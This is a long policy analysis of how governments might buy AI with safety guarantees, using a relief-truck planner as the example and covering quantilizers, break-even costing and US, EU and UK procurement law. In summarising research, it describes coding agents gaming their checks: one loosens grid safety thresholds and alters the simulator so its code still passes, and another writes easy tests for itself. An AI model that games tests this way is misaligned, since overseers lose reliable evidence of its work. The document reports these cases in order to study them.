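Verification can slow a product down. The verified version of seL4's fastest message-passing route takes 227 processor cycles, compared with 188 for the best unverified version. seL4's worst-case response to an interrupt is about ten times slower than seems achievable, because the faster design would require many more proofs. For the trucks, the equivalent loss comes from caution, since a checker that requires every shelter to stay above reserve even when drivers leave two hours late will reject some cheap plans.

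Mildly optimizing AI performs worse by design. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) conclude that quantilizers and satisficers, the latter of which take the first option that clears a threshold, would both carry "a significant performance cost". They don't expect either to be a cost-effective safety measure, because the restriction applies uniformly to everything the system plans or does.

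This is an informed judgement based on little measurement. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not tested most methods of limiting optimization in frontier systems, and ask for more evidence on the trade-off. Their company also sells capable AI and would bear the cost of restraining it. They are more favourable to two related methods, a "shield" that verifies the safety of an AI's actions, much like the agency's checker, and rewarding an AI for steps that an overseer approves of instead of for distant outcomes. In one experiment, the second method stopped a coding assistant from writing easy tests for itself and then passing them.

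A theoretical result points the other way. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an AI that pursues a proxy, a score that only approximates what its designer wants. In one example, a coding agent for an electricity grid is scored on how few power cuts occur. Most cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. They prove that, under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that fully pursues such a proxy does catastrophically badly unless the designer supplies an enormous amount of information about what matters. One strong assumption is that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about most others.

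They then limit the agent by having it choose a probability distribution P over its possible strategies that maximizes

λ · (expected proxy score under P) − (distance of P from P₀).

P₀ is a baseline, an even mix of the best strategies available to someone who knows nothing about the task, and the distance is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With λ near zero the agent stays at the baseline, and as λ grows it becomes a maximizer. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any limit on the information in the proxy, however small, some proxy within that limit beats the baseline at some positive λ, provided that some of the baseline strategies may be better than others.

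The theorem doesn't give the best λ or the size of the designer's gain, and it shows a gain only over a baseline that is harmless but incompetent. Marklund and colleagues concede that limits on capability reduce the value an AI can produce, but they point out that AI developers already use a related technique, keeping language models close to an earlier version during further training. Some restraint is evidently practical, and Marklund and Shah's groups disagree mainly about how much a strong optimizer would gain from an imperfect score.

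Mild optimization could also save computing time, although the evidence is narrow. *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi, 2021) compares finding the best strategy in a two-player game on a network with finding one that meets a set threshold. The threshold version is much faster to solve in some cases, but the fast method requires each step's cost to count for at most half as much as the previous step's, which doesn't suit ordinary totals such as a fuel bill. With the standard numerical method, the threshold version had no real advantage.

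### The truck planner in numbers

Suppose the costs of the dispatchers' plans are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and one plan in 10,000 is harmful in a way that the score misses. An unrestricted planner draws 1,000 plans each morning and picks the cheapest, while a quantilizer picks at random from the cheapest fraction q. These numbers are invented for illustration.

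| Planner | Average cost | Extra cost over the unrestricted planner | Most often it could pick a harmful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest of 1,000 | 68 | None | 1 day in 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 73 | 9% | 1 day in 100 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 82 | 22% | 1 day in 1,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 92 | 36% | 1 day in 5,000 |
| Dispatchers | 100 | 48% | 1 day in 10,000 |

The 22 percent extra cost for q = 0.1 depends heavily on the assumptions. If the unrestricted planner searched 10,000 plans instead of 1,000, its average cost would fall to about 61 and the quantilizer's extra cost would rise to 34 percent. The extra cost of restraint therefore rises as AI improves. If the dispatchers' plans were more alike, with a standard deviation of 2, the extra cost would be only 3 percent.

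Errors in the score also shrink the premium. If half of the variance in the scores is estimation error, the plan that appears to cost 68 actually costs about 84 on average, because the search tends to pick plans whose cost was underestimated. The quantilizer's plans actually cost about 91, which is 9 percent more. A vendor's demonstration that relies on predicted costs will therefore overstate the premium.

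### When the premium is worth paying

The agency should pay if what the guarantee costs each year is less than the accident losses it can expect to avoid:

V + P < (p₀ − p₁) × L

V is the yearly cost of verification, including the cost of the original proof, spread over the life of the contract. P is the yearly loss of performance. The chance of a serious accident in a year is p₀ without the guarantee and p₁ with it, and L is the loss from one accident.

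Suppose the dispatchers' plans cost $10 million a year to carry out and the unrestricted planner's plans cost $6.76 million. The proven checker costs $200,000 a year, including upkeep of the proof and the map, and its rejections add 1 percent to the cost of the planner's plans, or about $70,000. The checker lowers the yearly chance of a serious accident from 3 percent to 1 percent, and an accident costs $20 million. The agency pays about $270,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of $400,000, so it should buy the checker. The next table changes one input at a time.

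| Input | Assumed value | The agency should decline if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | $200,000 a year | Above $330,000 |
| Lost performance | $70,000 a year | Above $200,000, or 3% of the cost of the plans |
| Fall in the yearly chance of an accident | 2 percentage points | Below 1.35 points |
| Loss from an accident | $20 million | Below $13.5 million |

A redesign as disruptive as seL4's new access right could reverse the decision for a year, because it would add about $139,000 and take the verification bill past $330,000. But agencies that share a proof would each pay less, since the proof costs the same however many of them use it.

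Verifying the quantilizer with q = 0.1 costs little, but its lower performance costs about $1.5 million a year. If an accident again causes a $20 million loss, the quantilizer has to lower the yearly chance of one by more than 7 percentage points to be worth the extra cost. Whether it does depends on how the flaws in the score relate to harm.

If harmful plans are no more likely than others to score well, the unrestricted planner picks one about once in 10,000 days, as often as the dispatchers do. The quantilizer does no better, so the $1.5 million buys no added safety. But if the flaw makes harmful plans look cheapest, the unrestricted planner picks one whenever it finds one, on about one morning in ten. An accident within the year is then almost certain, while with the quantilizer the chance is at most 31 percent. Even if the agency corrects the score after the first accident, the quantilizer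 avoids an expected loss of about $14 million.

The 31 percent should still worry the agency. A risk of one day in 1,000 adds up over a year because the agency makes a plan every day. Its dispatchers would cause such an accident in only 3.6 percent of years. The quantilizer saves about $1.8 million a year compared with the dispatchers, but in the worst case the bound allows, it adds $5.4 million in expected losses. An agency that trusted only the bound would do better to keep its dispatchers, unless an accident cost less than about $6.5 million.

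### What nobody can estimate yet

Officials can reasonably estimate some of these inputs. Bidders can quote a price for the proof, and the agency can run two planners on data from last year's mornings to compare their costs. It can also put a value on a lost truck or a shelter without water, as governments already do for road safety.

The accident probabilities are much harder to establish. To show with 95 percent confidence that dispatchers write a harmful plan less than once in 10,000 days, the agency would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, of records with no harmful plan. A new AI planner has no such record. The agency also cannot derive p₁ from the proof, because p₁ depends on errors in the map and harms missing from the specification.

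Trials also can't show how the score's flaws relate to harm. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a measure fails in different ways at successively higher levels of optimization, and that failures in which a system works against its own overseers appear last. A planner that behaved well while searching 1,000 plans may fail when an upgrade lets it search a million, and the agency would then be relying on a cost comparison from the weaker version.

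For a general-purpose model, even L is unclear. If the worst outcome is a disabled power grid or something larger, almost any fall in its probability justifies almost any price, so the test no longer helps officials choose between bids. The test works best for narrow systems like the truck planner, where officials can also work backward from the price to the risk reduction that would justify it. They don't need to know the accident rate to judge whether the checker lowers it by at least 1.35 percentage points a year, and they can ask bidders for evidence of that reduction.

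## Do purchasing rules allow a government to demand verified AI and pay more for it?

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, a government may demand a safety guarantee and pay more for it if the guarantee meets a need of the purchase and officials can check it. The rules make it harder for a government to use its contracts to change how a whole industry behaves.

An agency can put a guarantee into a tender as a contract requirement, which every bid must meet, or as an award criterion, which gives extra credit to bids that offer it and may justify a higher price. A losing bidder can challenge either one, usually on different grounds.

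### American rules in the middle of a rewrite

U.S. agencies buy under statutes and the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a government-wide rulebook. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14275 began a rewrite meant to keep only the FAR provisions that are required by statute or necessary for sound purchasing. The FAR Council, which writes the rules, first posted model texts. The law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that virtually all agencies have adopted these texts as "class deviations", which are standing permissions to depart from the printed FAR.

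The second phase turns these texts into formal rules. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) announced the first of three batches of proposals in June 2026 (OMB 2026). The second batch, on 18 September, brought the total to eight of 12 planned rules, with no date for final versions. On 9 November an OMB official called the overhaul "in the middle of being completed", according to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026). As of December 2026, contracting officers therefore still work mainly from the deviations.

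Part 11 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), on how agencies describe their needs, matters most to anyone demanding a proof, but it is not in either of the first two batches of the FAR rewrite. An agency that wants its tender to remain valid after the rewrite should rely on the statutes, which the FAR Council cannot change.

### How far a requirement may restrict competition

The central statute is the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984. Under the section now at 41 U.S.C. § 3306, an agency may include restrictive requirements only to the extent that they are necessary to meet its needs or authorized by another law. A requirement for a proven checker is restrictive because most sellers of routing software have never proved anything about their code.

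A company that objects to a requirement can file a bid protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, which also rules on disputes over federal contracts. GAO can only recommend a remedy, but agencies nearly always accept its recommendations. When a protester calls a requirement unduly restrictive, the agency has to show that it is reasonably necessary. GAO then examines whether the agency's explanation stands up to logical scrutiny, not whether a different requirement would have been wiser.

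This test favours an agency buying safety. GAO has long held that when a requirement concerns human safety or national defence, an agency may seek the highest possible reliability and effectiveness, not merely reasonable results. A requirement also isn't unlawful just because a particular firm finds it burdensome or impossible to meet. The relief agency could therefore defend requiring a proof that no overloaded truck will be sent over a bridge, if its file explained why tests weren't enough. It would find it harder to defend requiring the seller to verify its entire AI model, because the checker already provides the guarantee about the plans.

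If only one firm can meet the requirement, the agency may buy from it without competition, but normally has to justify this in writing and get approval. For small purchases, the September proposal for Part 13 would only require officials using simplified procedures to document the decision to use a single source and the reason for it. Those procedures generally apply up to $350,000, so they would cover the lowest estimate for the agency's checker, about $250,000. Urgency is another exception, but an agency may not rely on it when its own lack of planning created the rush, so a relief agency that expects floods every spring should buy its checker well before then.

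Agencies also lose protests by enforcing conditions they never announced. In one case quoted on Wifcon, a website that collects protest decisions, an agency screened proposals for strict compliance with its instructions. GAO pointed out that the evaluation criteria did not mention this pass/fail check. A safety team would have the same problem if it decided it wanted a machine-checked proof only after reading the bids.

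The word "verified" would also be open to dispute. In a case excerpted in Wifcon's *FAR 11*, a protester argued that "effectiveness" has a recognised medical meaning, and that the winner's peer-reviewed studies didn't show its product was effective in that sense or even in the ordinary one. If a tender asked for "verified safe" AI, a losing bidder could similarly argue that the winning system wasn't "verified" in the computer science sense or "safe" in the ordinary sense.

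### Paying a premium

Federal agencies must consider price in every competition, but they don't have to choose the lowest bid. In a "lowest price technically acceptable" competition, the agency takes the cheapest bid that meets the requirements, so a bidder gets no credit for offering a stronger guarantee than required. In a "best-value tradeoff", the agency may choose a more expensive bid if its other merits justify the higher price. In 2018 Congress told civilian agencies to avoid the lowest-price method, where practicable, when they buy mainly information technology or cybersecurity services. This supports using a tradeoff to buy an AI planner.

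The premium can be large. In another decision quoted on Wifcon, GAO upheld an award even though the protester's quotation was about 46 percent lower than the winner's, so the winner's price was roughly 85 percent higher. Based on the protester's past performance, the official had reasonably concluded that the risk of poor work outweighed the savings.

An agency's records must support its decision to pay more. GAO (1995) found a best-value decision challenged by RJO Enterprises unreasonable because the agency had applied minimum requirements it never stated, evaluated the bidders' staff unequally, and given no other justification for choosing higher-priced bids. An agency that wants to pay for safety should therefore list safety assurance among its evaluation factors, state how much weight it carries against price, and explain in writing why the winner's assurance is worth the extra money.

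The FAR's traditional text doesn't require officials to express the tradeoff in dollars. But for the truck planner, the file could include the break-even calculation and explain why officials believed the checker would lower the yearly accident risk by at least 1.35 percentage points, the reduction needed to justify its cost. A protester would find this harder to challenge than a precise forecast of avoided accidents.

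Under the September proposals, a "deficiency" would mean a failure to meet a material term of the tender, such as price, quantity, quality or delivery, according to National Law Review's *5 FAR Overhaul Changes Government Contractors Should Watch* (2026). A combination of weaknesses that made a bid too risky would no longer count as a deficiency. A safety requirement would then need to be an explicit material term, because officials could not rely on a general sense that a bid was unsafe. Officials could also negotiate more than once with one bidder without doing so with the others. This could help engineers settle the exact wording of a formal specification, though a bidder that got fewer rounds would probably complain.

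### The preference for commercial products

The *commercial item preference* is a bigger obstacle than the competition rules. The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 requires agencies, as far as practicable, to define their needs so that commercial products can compete, and to research the market before ordering something custom-made. Many companies sell routing software, but none is known to sell a planner with a machine-checked safety guarantee.

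Courts enforce the U.S. government's preference for commercial products. When the U.S. Army planned to have a contractor develop a new intelligence data system, the software company Palantir sued, arguing that the Army hadn't properly considered products already on sale. In *Palantir USG v. United States* (2018), a federal appeals court agreed and upheld an order stopping the award until the Army did so. An agency buying a verified planner needs a record of which commercial products it examined, whether minor changes would have made them suitable, and which need they failed to meet.

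The Trump administration has strengthened the preference. Executive Order 14271, from April 2025, requires officials to seek a senior official's approval for non-commercial purchases and support the request with market research and a price analysis. The proposed Part 12 would restate the policy as a directive. Agencies would also have to look first at contracts the government has designated for "required use". The head of the contracting office would have to approve any exception, and the relief agency might need one before issuing its own tender.

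The overhauled Part 12 restricts agencies from demanding information that a commercial software seller doesn't customarily give its customers, which almost certainly includes formal specifications and proofs. But Wiley's lawyers note that the September proposal adds an exception for documentation of specific changes that the government pays for to make commercial software meet the tender's requirements. The vendor would have to price this documentation, and the government would still need the vendor's agreement for any further rights to the software.

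These rules favor a tender that splits the purchase in two. The agency can buy a commercial planner as it is, without proof, and pay separately for the small checker that examines its plans. Only the checker then involves custom work and unusual documentation. If the checker counts as a modification of the planner, the new exception could cover its proof. Otherwise, the agency needs approval for only one small non-commercial purchase.

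New contract terms face a similar barrier. National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026) explains that an agency generally needs a deviation, meaning approval to depart from the standard rules, to add a clause not prescribed for commercial purchases. New clauses are still possible. The General Services Administration, which runs government-wide purchasing, used a class deviation to introduce its data-protection clause for language models in October 2026, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026).

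### When no consensus standard exists

When an agency describes the guarantee, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 and OMB's Circular A-119 also direct it to use voluntary consensus standards, written by bodies in which industry and other interests take part, instead of standards unique to the government. The agency may depart from this if a consensus standard would be unlawful or impractical, and it may write its own standard if no suitable one exists.

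The agency would probably have to write its own requirements for the truck planner. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers how an organisation runs its AI work, so a certified company could still sell a planner that overloads bridges. ISO/IEC 24029-2 is closer because it describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, but it doesn't set the bridge and shelter rules or the strength of proof that the agency needs. A bidder with either certificate might argue that the agency must accept it. The agency's best reply is to name the need the standard doesn't address.

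Without a standard, the agency has to define the guarantee itself, and bidders can challenge each definition. Other agencies may also write slightly different versions, so that a seller has to prove again for each customer that its product qualifies. A consensus standard would reduce this repeated work, but technical committees usually take years, and the companies that sell unverified AI would have seats on them.

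### What a president may order

An agency can buy a checker without a presidential order, but a president who wanted verified AI to become normal might tell every agency to demand it. The main authority for doing so is the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, often called the Procurement Act. It lets the president set policies to carry out the Act, whose stated purpose is an "economical and efficient system" of federal purchasing.

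The most generous reading came in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). To slow inflation, President Carter had ordered companies with federal contracts above $5 million to certify that they followed his voluntary limits on wage and price increases. Unions sued, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the order because it found the policy closely enough linked to economical, efficient purchasing. The court accepted that the government would sometimes have to reject the lowest bidder, since the president could reasonably expect lower prices on other contracts to more than make up the difference.

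*Kahn* helps a government that wants to change the market, because Carter's purpose extended far beyond the products agencies were buying. He accepted higher prices on some contracts in return for expected savings later. A president could likewise argue that paying more for verified AI early on would lower later prices or prevent costly accidents. But the court warned that it was not giving the president a blank cheque.

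The contractor vaccine mandate tested how far this authority extends. In September 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to require that contractors follow federal COVID-19 guidance, which called for most of their workers to be vaccinated. The government argued that fewer sick workers would mean fewer delays and lower costs. Between August 2022 and January 2023, federal appeals courts covering Georgia, Louisiana and Kentucky refused to let the government enforce the mandate against the states and others that had challenged it. In the Kentucky case, the court read "economical and efficient" as a description of the government's purchasing system, not of how contractors run their businesses. In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), the court reasoned that purchasing statutes let agencies impose restrictions a particular project needs, but do not let them impose one public-health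 condition in contracts of almost every kind.

Another appeals court, covering the western states, upheld the mandate in April 2023. Biden withdrew it the next month, and the court later vacated its ruling as moot, so the Supreme Court never settled the dispute. Appeals courts later also split over Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors' employees, with two upholding the order and one rejecting it before President Trump revoked it in 2025.

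Older labour-law cases help show where buying ends and regulating begins. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a state law against buying from companies that had repeatedly violated federal labour law, because the state was punishing conduct rather than choosing a product. In *Boston Harbor* (1993), it let a state agency require a labour agreement on a single harbour clean-up, as a private owner might. The court that decided *Kahn* applied this distinction in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996) when it rejected President Clinton's order against contracting with companies that permanently replaced strikers.

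These cases would probably support a presidential order that agencies demand a proven checker for the AI planners they use to route trucks, especially if the order explained which losses it would prevent. They give little support to an order that every contractor use only verified AI throughout its own business. The government would argue that safer contractors cause fewer delays, but nearly the same argument failed in three of the four vaccine cases. Courts in different parts of the country could disagree about an order that covered only the AI contractors use to perform federal work.

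Even an order that survives in court may not last. The vaccine mandate lasted about 20 months, and a company deciding whether to spend years learning to prove software correct would take that into account. Congress could pass a statute, which would be a firmer basis and would also remove the objection that the president lacked authority.

### The European Union

EU member states buy under national laws that implement Directive 2014/24/EU. Article 42 lets a buyer specify performance or functional requirements, or refer to standards as long as it accepts equivalents. The requirements must be proportionate and must not create unjustified obstacles to competition. A requirement for "a checker that never releases a plan that overloads a bridge" fits these rules better than a demand for a particular proof tool.

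The buyer may also ask for a label as evidence. Under Article 43, the label's criteria must concern the product being bought and be objectively verifiable. They must also come from an open process and be set by a third party over which the bidder has no decisive influence. The buyer must accept equivalent labels, and other suitable proof from a bidder that could not get the label in time through no fault of its own. There is no established label for guaranteed-safe AI, and a vendor's own "safe AI" badge would not qualify because the vendor controls it.

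A buyer can pay more by scoring bids on quality as well as price. Article 67 of the directive's *Rules on Public Contracts* allows any quality criterion linked to the subject matter of the contract. A criterion can concern how the seller produced the item, even if the production method isn't evident in the finished product. Buyers must publish the weight of each criterion, or the order of importance if weighting isn't possible.

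Spanish review bodies have disagreed about how closely an award criterion must be linked to the subject of the contract. University of Alcalá (2026) describes a restrictive reading that admits only criteria that directly improve the performance or quality of the deliverable. On that reading, a bidder could object that a proof changes nothing, because the software runs equally well without it. The text of Article 67 favours the broader view. The agency can also avoid the dispute by scoring what the checker does, since a checker that keeps shelters supplied when a driver is late clearly makes the planner better.

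Under Article 68, a buyer can also use life-cycle costing, which compares what each product will cost to acquire, use, maintain and dispose of. A strict life-cycle comparison would include the cost of a safety guarantee but miss most of its benefit, because nobody can reliably estimate the value of the accidents avoided. An agency would do better to score the guarantee as quality.

### The criterion nobody could check

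In the most important European precedent, the Austrian state invited bids to supply electricity to federal offices and gave 45 percent of the marks for electricity from renewable sources. It admitted that it had no technical means of checking where the power came from. It based those marks on the amount of renewable electricity a bidder could supply beyond the offices' expected consumption.

In *EVN AG and Wienstrom GmbH v Republik Österreich* (2003), the European Court of Justice accepted that a buyer may reward an environmental benefit and give it 45 percent of the marks. The Czech labour ministry's guide to the case, *Rozsudek Soudního dvora Evropské unie C-448/01 ENV AG a Wienstrom GmbH* (2021), emphasises that the criterion doesn't need to bring the buyer any direct economic gain. This matters for safety because many of the people a relief truck could harm are not the agency's employees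 or customers.

But the criterion itself was unlawful in two respects. A buyer that neither intends nor is able to check claims treats bidders unequally, because an exaggerating bidder can beat an honest one. The marks for surplus electricity were also unrelated to the power Austria was buying. The tender also hadn't stated the period over which bidders should count their renewable supply. *EVN AG et Wienstrom GmbH v Republik Osterreich*, a British law site's summary of the case, quotes the rule that reasonably well-informed and diligent bidders must all be able to interpret a criterion the same way. Once a review body finds an award criterion unlawful, the buyer must cancel the tender and start again.

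Article 67 now requires buyers to accompany their criteria with specifications that let them check bidders' information effectively, and to check it in case of doubt. For AI, how easily a buyer can do this depends on the kind of evidence. An agency can rerun a machine-checked proof itself, but it can't confirm a vendor's statement that its model "fails less than once in a million uses" without the complete test records and the means to repeat some of the tests. If a vendor claimed that its planner was a quantilizer but gave no access to the base distribution, the agency couldn't check the claim, much as the Austrian buyer couldn't check bidders' claims about renewable electricity.

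Whether a buyer may take a seller's word on a mandatory requirement is less settled. In the 2016 Scottish case *Boston Scientific v Common Services Agency*, a judge accepted a tender that relied on self-certification backed by financial penalties. In *A strange Scottish case on evaluation of tenders*, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells argues that the EVN judgment should have been enough to quash the award. His view is more persuasive for safety. A penalty may deter a seller who expects the agency to discover a false claim, but the rarest failures are the least likely to appear during the contract.

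A buyer with a duty to verify also needs somebody able to do it. *Challenges in AI Public Procurement* (2025) lists the gap in expertise between public buyers and AI vendors among the field's main difficulties. A small agency could write a valid criterion and still breach its duty because nobody on its staff could run the proof checker. It would have to hire an independent evaluator before issuing the tender.

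### The proposed EU regulation

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the three procurement directives with one regulation that applies directly in every member state. Quality would normally have to count for at least 30 percent of the marks. Buyers could still award on price alone if the specifications or contract conditions secured quality well enough, according to the Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*. Award criteria would still have to be linked to the subject of the contract, and buyers could negotiate in every procedure. They would also have to consider cybersecurity and other security risks throughout a purchase.

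These changes would help buyers who want verified AI but would not require anyone to buy it. Buyers would have full discretion over quality criteria, so an agency could fill the 30 percent with delivery times and after-sales service. A new innovation procedure would allow development and purchase in one process, which matters for a product that isn't yet on the market.

A European tender issued before about the end of 2029 will almost certainly follow the 2014 directive. The law firm Jones Day considers adoption of the proposed EU Public Procurement Act unlikely before late 2027 (*Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*, 2026). The new rules would then apply two years after entry into force, according to a summary by another law firm, Loyens & Loeff (*From three Directives to one Regulation*).

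### The United Kingdom

The UK replaced most of its EU-derived rules with the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025. Buyers now choose the "most advantageous tender" instead of the "most economically advantageous" one. Section 23 requires award criteria to relate to the subject matter, to be clear, measurable and specific, and to be proportionate to the contract. Section 56 requires buyers to describe performance or function instead of design where they appropriately can. A provable rule about bridges easily meets these conditions, but "trustworthy AI" would be hard to measure. The Act also allows direct awards for prototypes and development work. Scottish authorities mostly remain under separate regulations based on the EU directive, so the question raised in *Boston Scientific* is still relevant there.

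### A draft requirement for the truck planner

A requirement that could survive in all three systems might read as follows.

> The contractor shall deliver a checker, separate from the planning software, that releases a plan to drivers only if, according to the agency's current map and stock records, (a) no truck exceeds the load limit of any bridge on its route and (b) every shelter keeps at least one day's supplies until its next delivery. The contractor shall deliver the source code and evidence that no input can cause the checker to release a plan that breaks either rule. The agency shall be able to recheck this evidence without the contractor's help. A machine-checked proof or any other evidence that establishes the same result is acceptable. The checker shall accept at least 95 percent of the compliant sample plans published with this tender.

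The wording sets no requirements for the planner itself, so bidders can offer any AI model. The government would also have to include a formal version of rules (a) and (b) in the tender, and would label the whole paragraph a material term on the cover page.

In the United States, a vendor of commercial routing software that wanted the requirement removed would have to protest before the bid deadline, because GAO normally dismisses later complaints about defects that were visible in the tender. The vendor would argue that a proof is unnecessary because its product has routed trucks safely for ten years, and that the agency was demanding a custom product and documents that software companies don't hand over. To defend the requirement, the agency would need a file containing its market research, an engineer's explanation of why past trips can't rule out a rare overload, and a separate price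 line for the checker.

After the award, a losing bidder would have to challenge the decision instead, and its best argument would be that the winner never met the requirement. For example, officials might have accepted 50,000 successful tests as "other evidence", or a proof that covered trucks but assumed they carried no passengers. GAO sustains protests when an agency waives a material requirement for one bidder and thereby harms another. The formal version of the rules protects the agency too, because officials can compare the theorem in the bid with the one in the tender.

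### A draft award criterion

The agency may also want to pay for a guarantee that holds when the day goes badly. A European version could be:

> Price counts for 70 points, calculated as 70 × lowest price ÷ bid price. Quality counts for 30, including 15 for resilience. A bidder earns 5 resilience points for each of these events if it proves that released plans still meet rules (a) and (b) when the event happens during the day of the plan: one driver leaves up to two hours late; any one bridge closes; demand at any one shelter is up to 20 percent above forecast. Bidders must submit each proof with the bid. The agency will rerun it and award no points if it fails.

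The points set a limit on the premium. Suppose two bids are equal on everything else. The cheaper one gets all W price points and no resilience points. The dearer one costs a fraction r more and gets all V resilience points. The dearer bid wins if

W / (1 + r) + V > W, which means r < V / (W − V).

With W = 70 and V = 15, the limit is about 27 percent. If the resilient version cost $200,000 a year more than a $500,000 planner, a 40 percent premium, the agency would have to assign more than 20 points to resilience. Officials should do this calculation before publishing the tender, since they can't change the weights after they see the prices.

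A bidder that lost the Austrian tender to the more expensive planner might argue that no shelter has ever seen demand rise by 20 percent in a day, so the agency was rewarding protection it didn't need. The agency could answer this with records from past floods, but it couldn't defend a criterion that rewarded a proof for 10,000 trucks if it owned only 100. The bidder could also say that the agency was unable to rerun the proofs, or that it chose the three events because one favoured vendor had already covered them. Consulting several vendors in advance and publishing the reasons for choosing each event would help with the last complaint.

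The cost of bidding is the weakest point of this approach, because each bidder has to finish its proofs before it knows whether it has won, and the checker alone may cost several hundred thousand dollars. If the agency accepted promises to supply the proofs later, it would be scoring claims it couldn't yet check. It could instead pay several bidders for their development work, but a simple purchase would then become one carried out in stages.

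American officials could use the same three events without the formula, as long as they stated the weight of resilience relative to price. A protest would then focus on the written tradeoff. If officials wrote only that the winner was "more robust", GAO could well find the premium unsupported. They would have a stronger case if they estimated how often bridges close in a flood season and what a missed delivery costs.

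A requirement for mild optimization would be harder to defend than either draft. A rule that the seller's AI must pick one of the agency's own ten plans each morning would be clear and easy to check, but it prescribes a method instead of a result. A protester would ask what need the rule serves, and the agency has no evidence yet that flaws in its score make harmful plans look better than they are. Officials could justify a rule based on a bridge's posted load limit much more easily.

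## What has the U.S. government used its AI buying power for so far?

Federal agencies have used their AI buying power to get things such as documents, political neutrality, control over government data and, at the Pentagon, permission to use AI for any lawful purpose. When one company refused that permission for two uses, partly because it considered its model too unreliable for them, the Pentagon barred its products from defence work. As of December 2026, none of the main federal rules on buying AI required a proof of safety or a numerical limit on the risk of harm.

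### The White House memos

OMB's memos bind agencies, which pass their requirements on to sellers through contracts. In October 2024, under President Biden, OMB released M-24-18, a memo on buying AI responsibly. Agencies buying AI that could affect people's safety or rights had to write contracts that let them follow OMB's risk rules. Those rules included a test in realistic conditions and an evaluation by people who hadn't developed the system. Where appropriate, sellers also had to report serious incidents and malfunctions, generally within 72 hours.

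M-24-18 is probably the closest OMB has come to requiring agencies to base AI purchases on independent evidence of safety. But an agency's own staff could do the evaluation, and OMB set no passing score. A seller could satisfy the memo with good test results, which are only a level 2 verifier in Dalrymple and colleagues' terms.

The memo's main requirements applied to tenders issued from 23 March 2025, but OMB, by then under President Trump, replaced the memo with M-25-22 eleven days later, on 3 April. The new memo puts more weight on competition, control of government data and American-made AI. It keeps part of the earlier approach for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their likely effects, monitor them afterwards and make sure people can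 intervene.

The relief agency's truck planner would probably count as high-impact. A proven checker would give the agency strong evidence for its file, but a seller with ordinary test results could also meet the memo's requirements. If a high-impact system falls short, the agency normally has to stop using it. The seller pays no fine under the memo and faces only the penalties in its own contract.

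President Trump's main addition concerns political bias. Executive Order 14319, from July 2025, requires agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. OMB turned this into purchasing instructions in memo M-26-04. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies to ask every seller of a language model for four things:

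- the developer's acceptable-use policy
- a model, system or data card, which usually summarises the training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report biased outputs

An agency may ask for more, such as bias test results, if its planned use calls for it. The memo covers every language model that a federal agency buys, except those in national security systems, where Vought only encourages agencies to follow it. He tells agencies to make the requirements material to payment, so that they can terminate the contract for default if a seller refuses to correct a violation. Under the executive order, the seller then bears the cost of removing the system. Neither of the general AI memos set a comparable penalty for violating safety requirements.

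In M-26-04, Vought notes that agencies may also use the disclosures to compare bids, provided that the tender includes a relevant evaluation factor. An agency that wants more than neutrality could therefore give credit for the risk evidence in a system card without any new rule. But he also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, making sellers disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. Proving something about a neural network itself requires the weights, which is one more reason to prove properties of the small checker rather than of the planner's network.

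The Pentagon has since applied these instructions to its own purchasing. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October 2026 from John Tenaglia, who heads defence contracting policy. The memo provides standard wording for tenders and contracts, and a form on which the office that needs the AI selects the documents it wants. Tenaglia called compliance with the White House directives mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the wording to the risk of the purchase. The templates cover truthfulness and neutrality, so a commander who wanted a limit on how often a targeting aid misidentifies a vehicle would have to write that requirement separately.

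### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) has gone further than OMB by writing contract language that binds sellers directly. It published drafts of its clause, 552.239-7001, in March and June 2026 and issued the final version on 28 September as a class deviation, effective 19 October for new GSA tenders. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts, and a formal rulemaking with another round of comments is due to follow. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reported a plan to add the clause to GSA's main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts on 6 November.

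The drafts drew heavy criticism from industry, and GSA gave way on several points.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Any AI capability | Any contract in which a language model processes government data | Purchases where a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of it |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Ban dropped | Sellers must maximise use of U.S. systems and disclose changes made for foreign governments |
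| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to make the system neutral and nonpartisan | Detailed ban on introducing partisan bias | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| 72-hour security notice | Any confirmed or suspected incident | Any incident affecting a contractor that handles government data | Incidents affecting the contracted model that may affect government data |
| Suspension of use | Until the seller fixes the problem | Until the seller fixes the problem | At any time |
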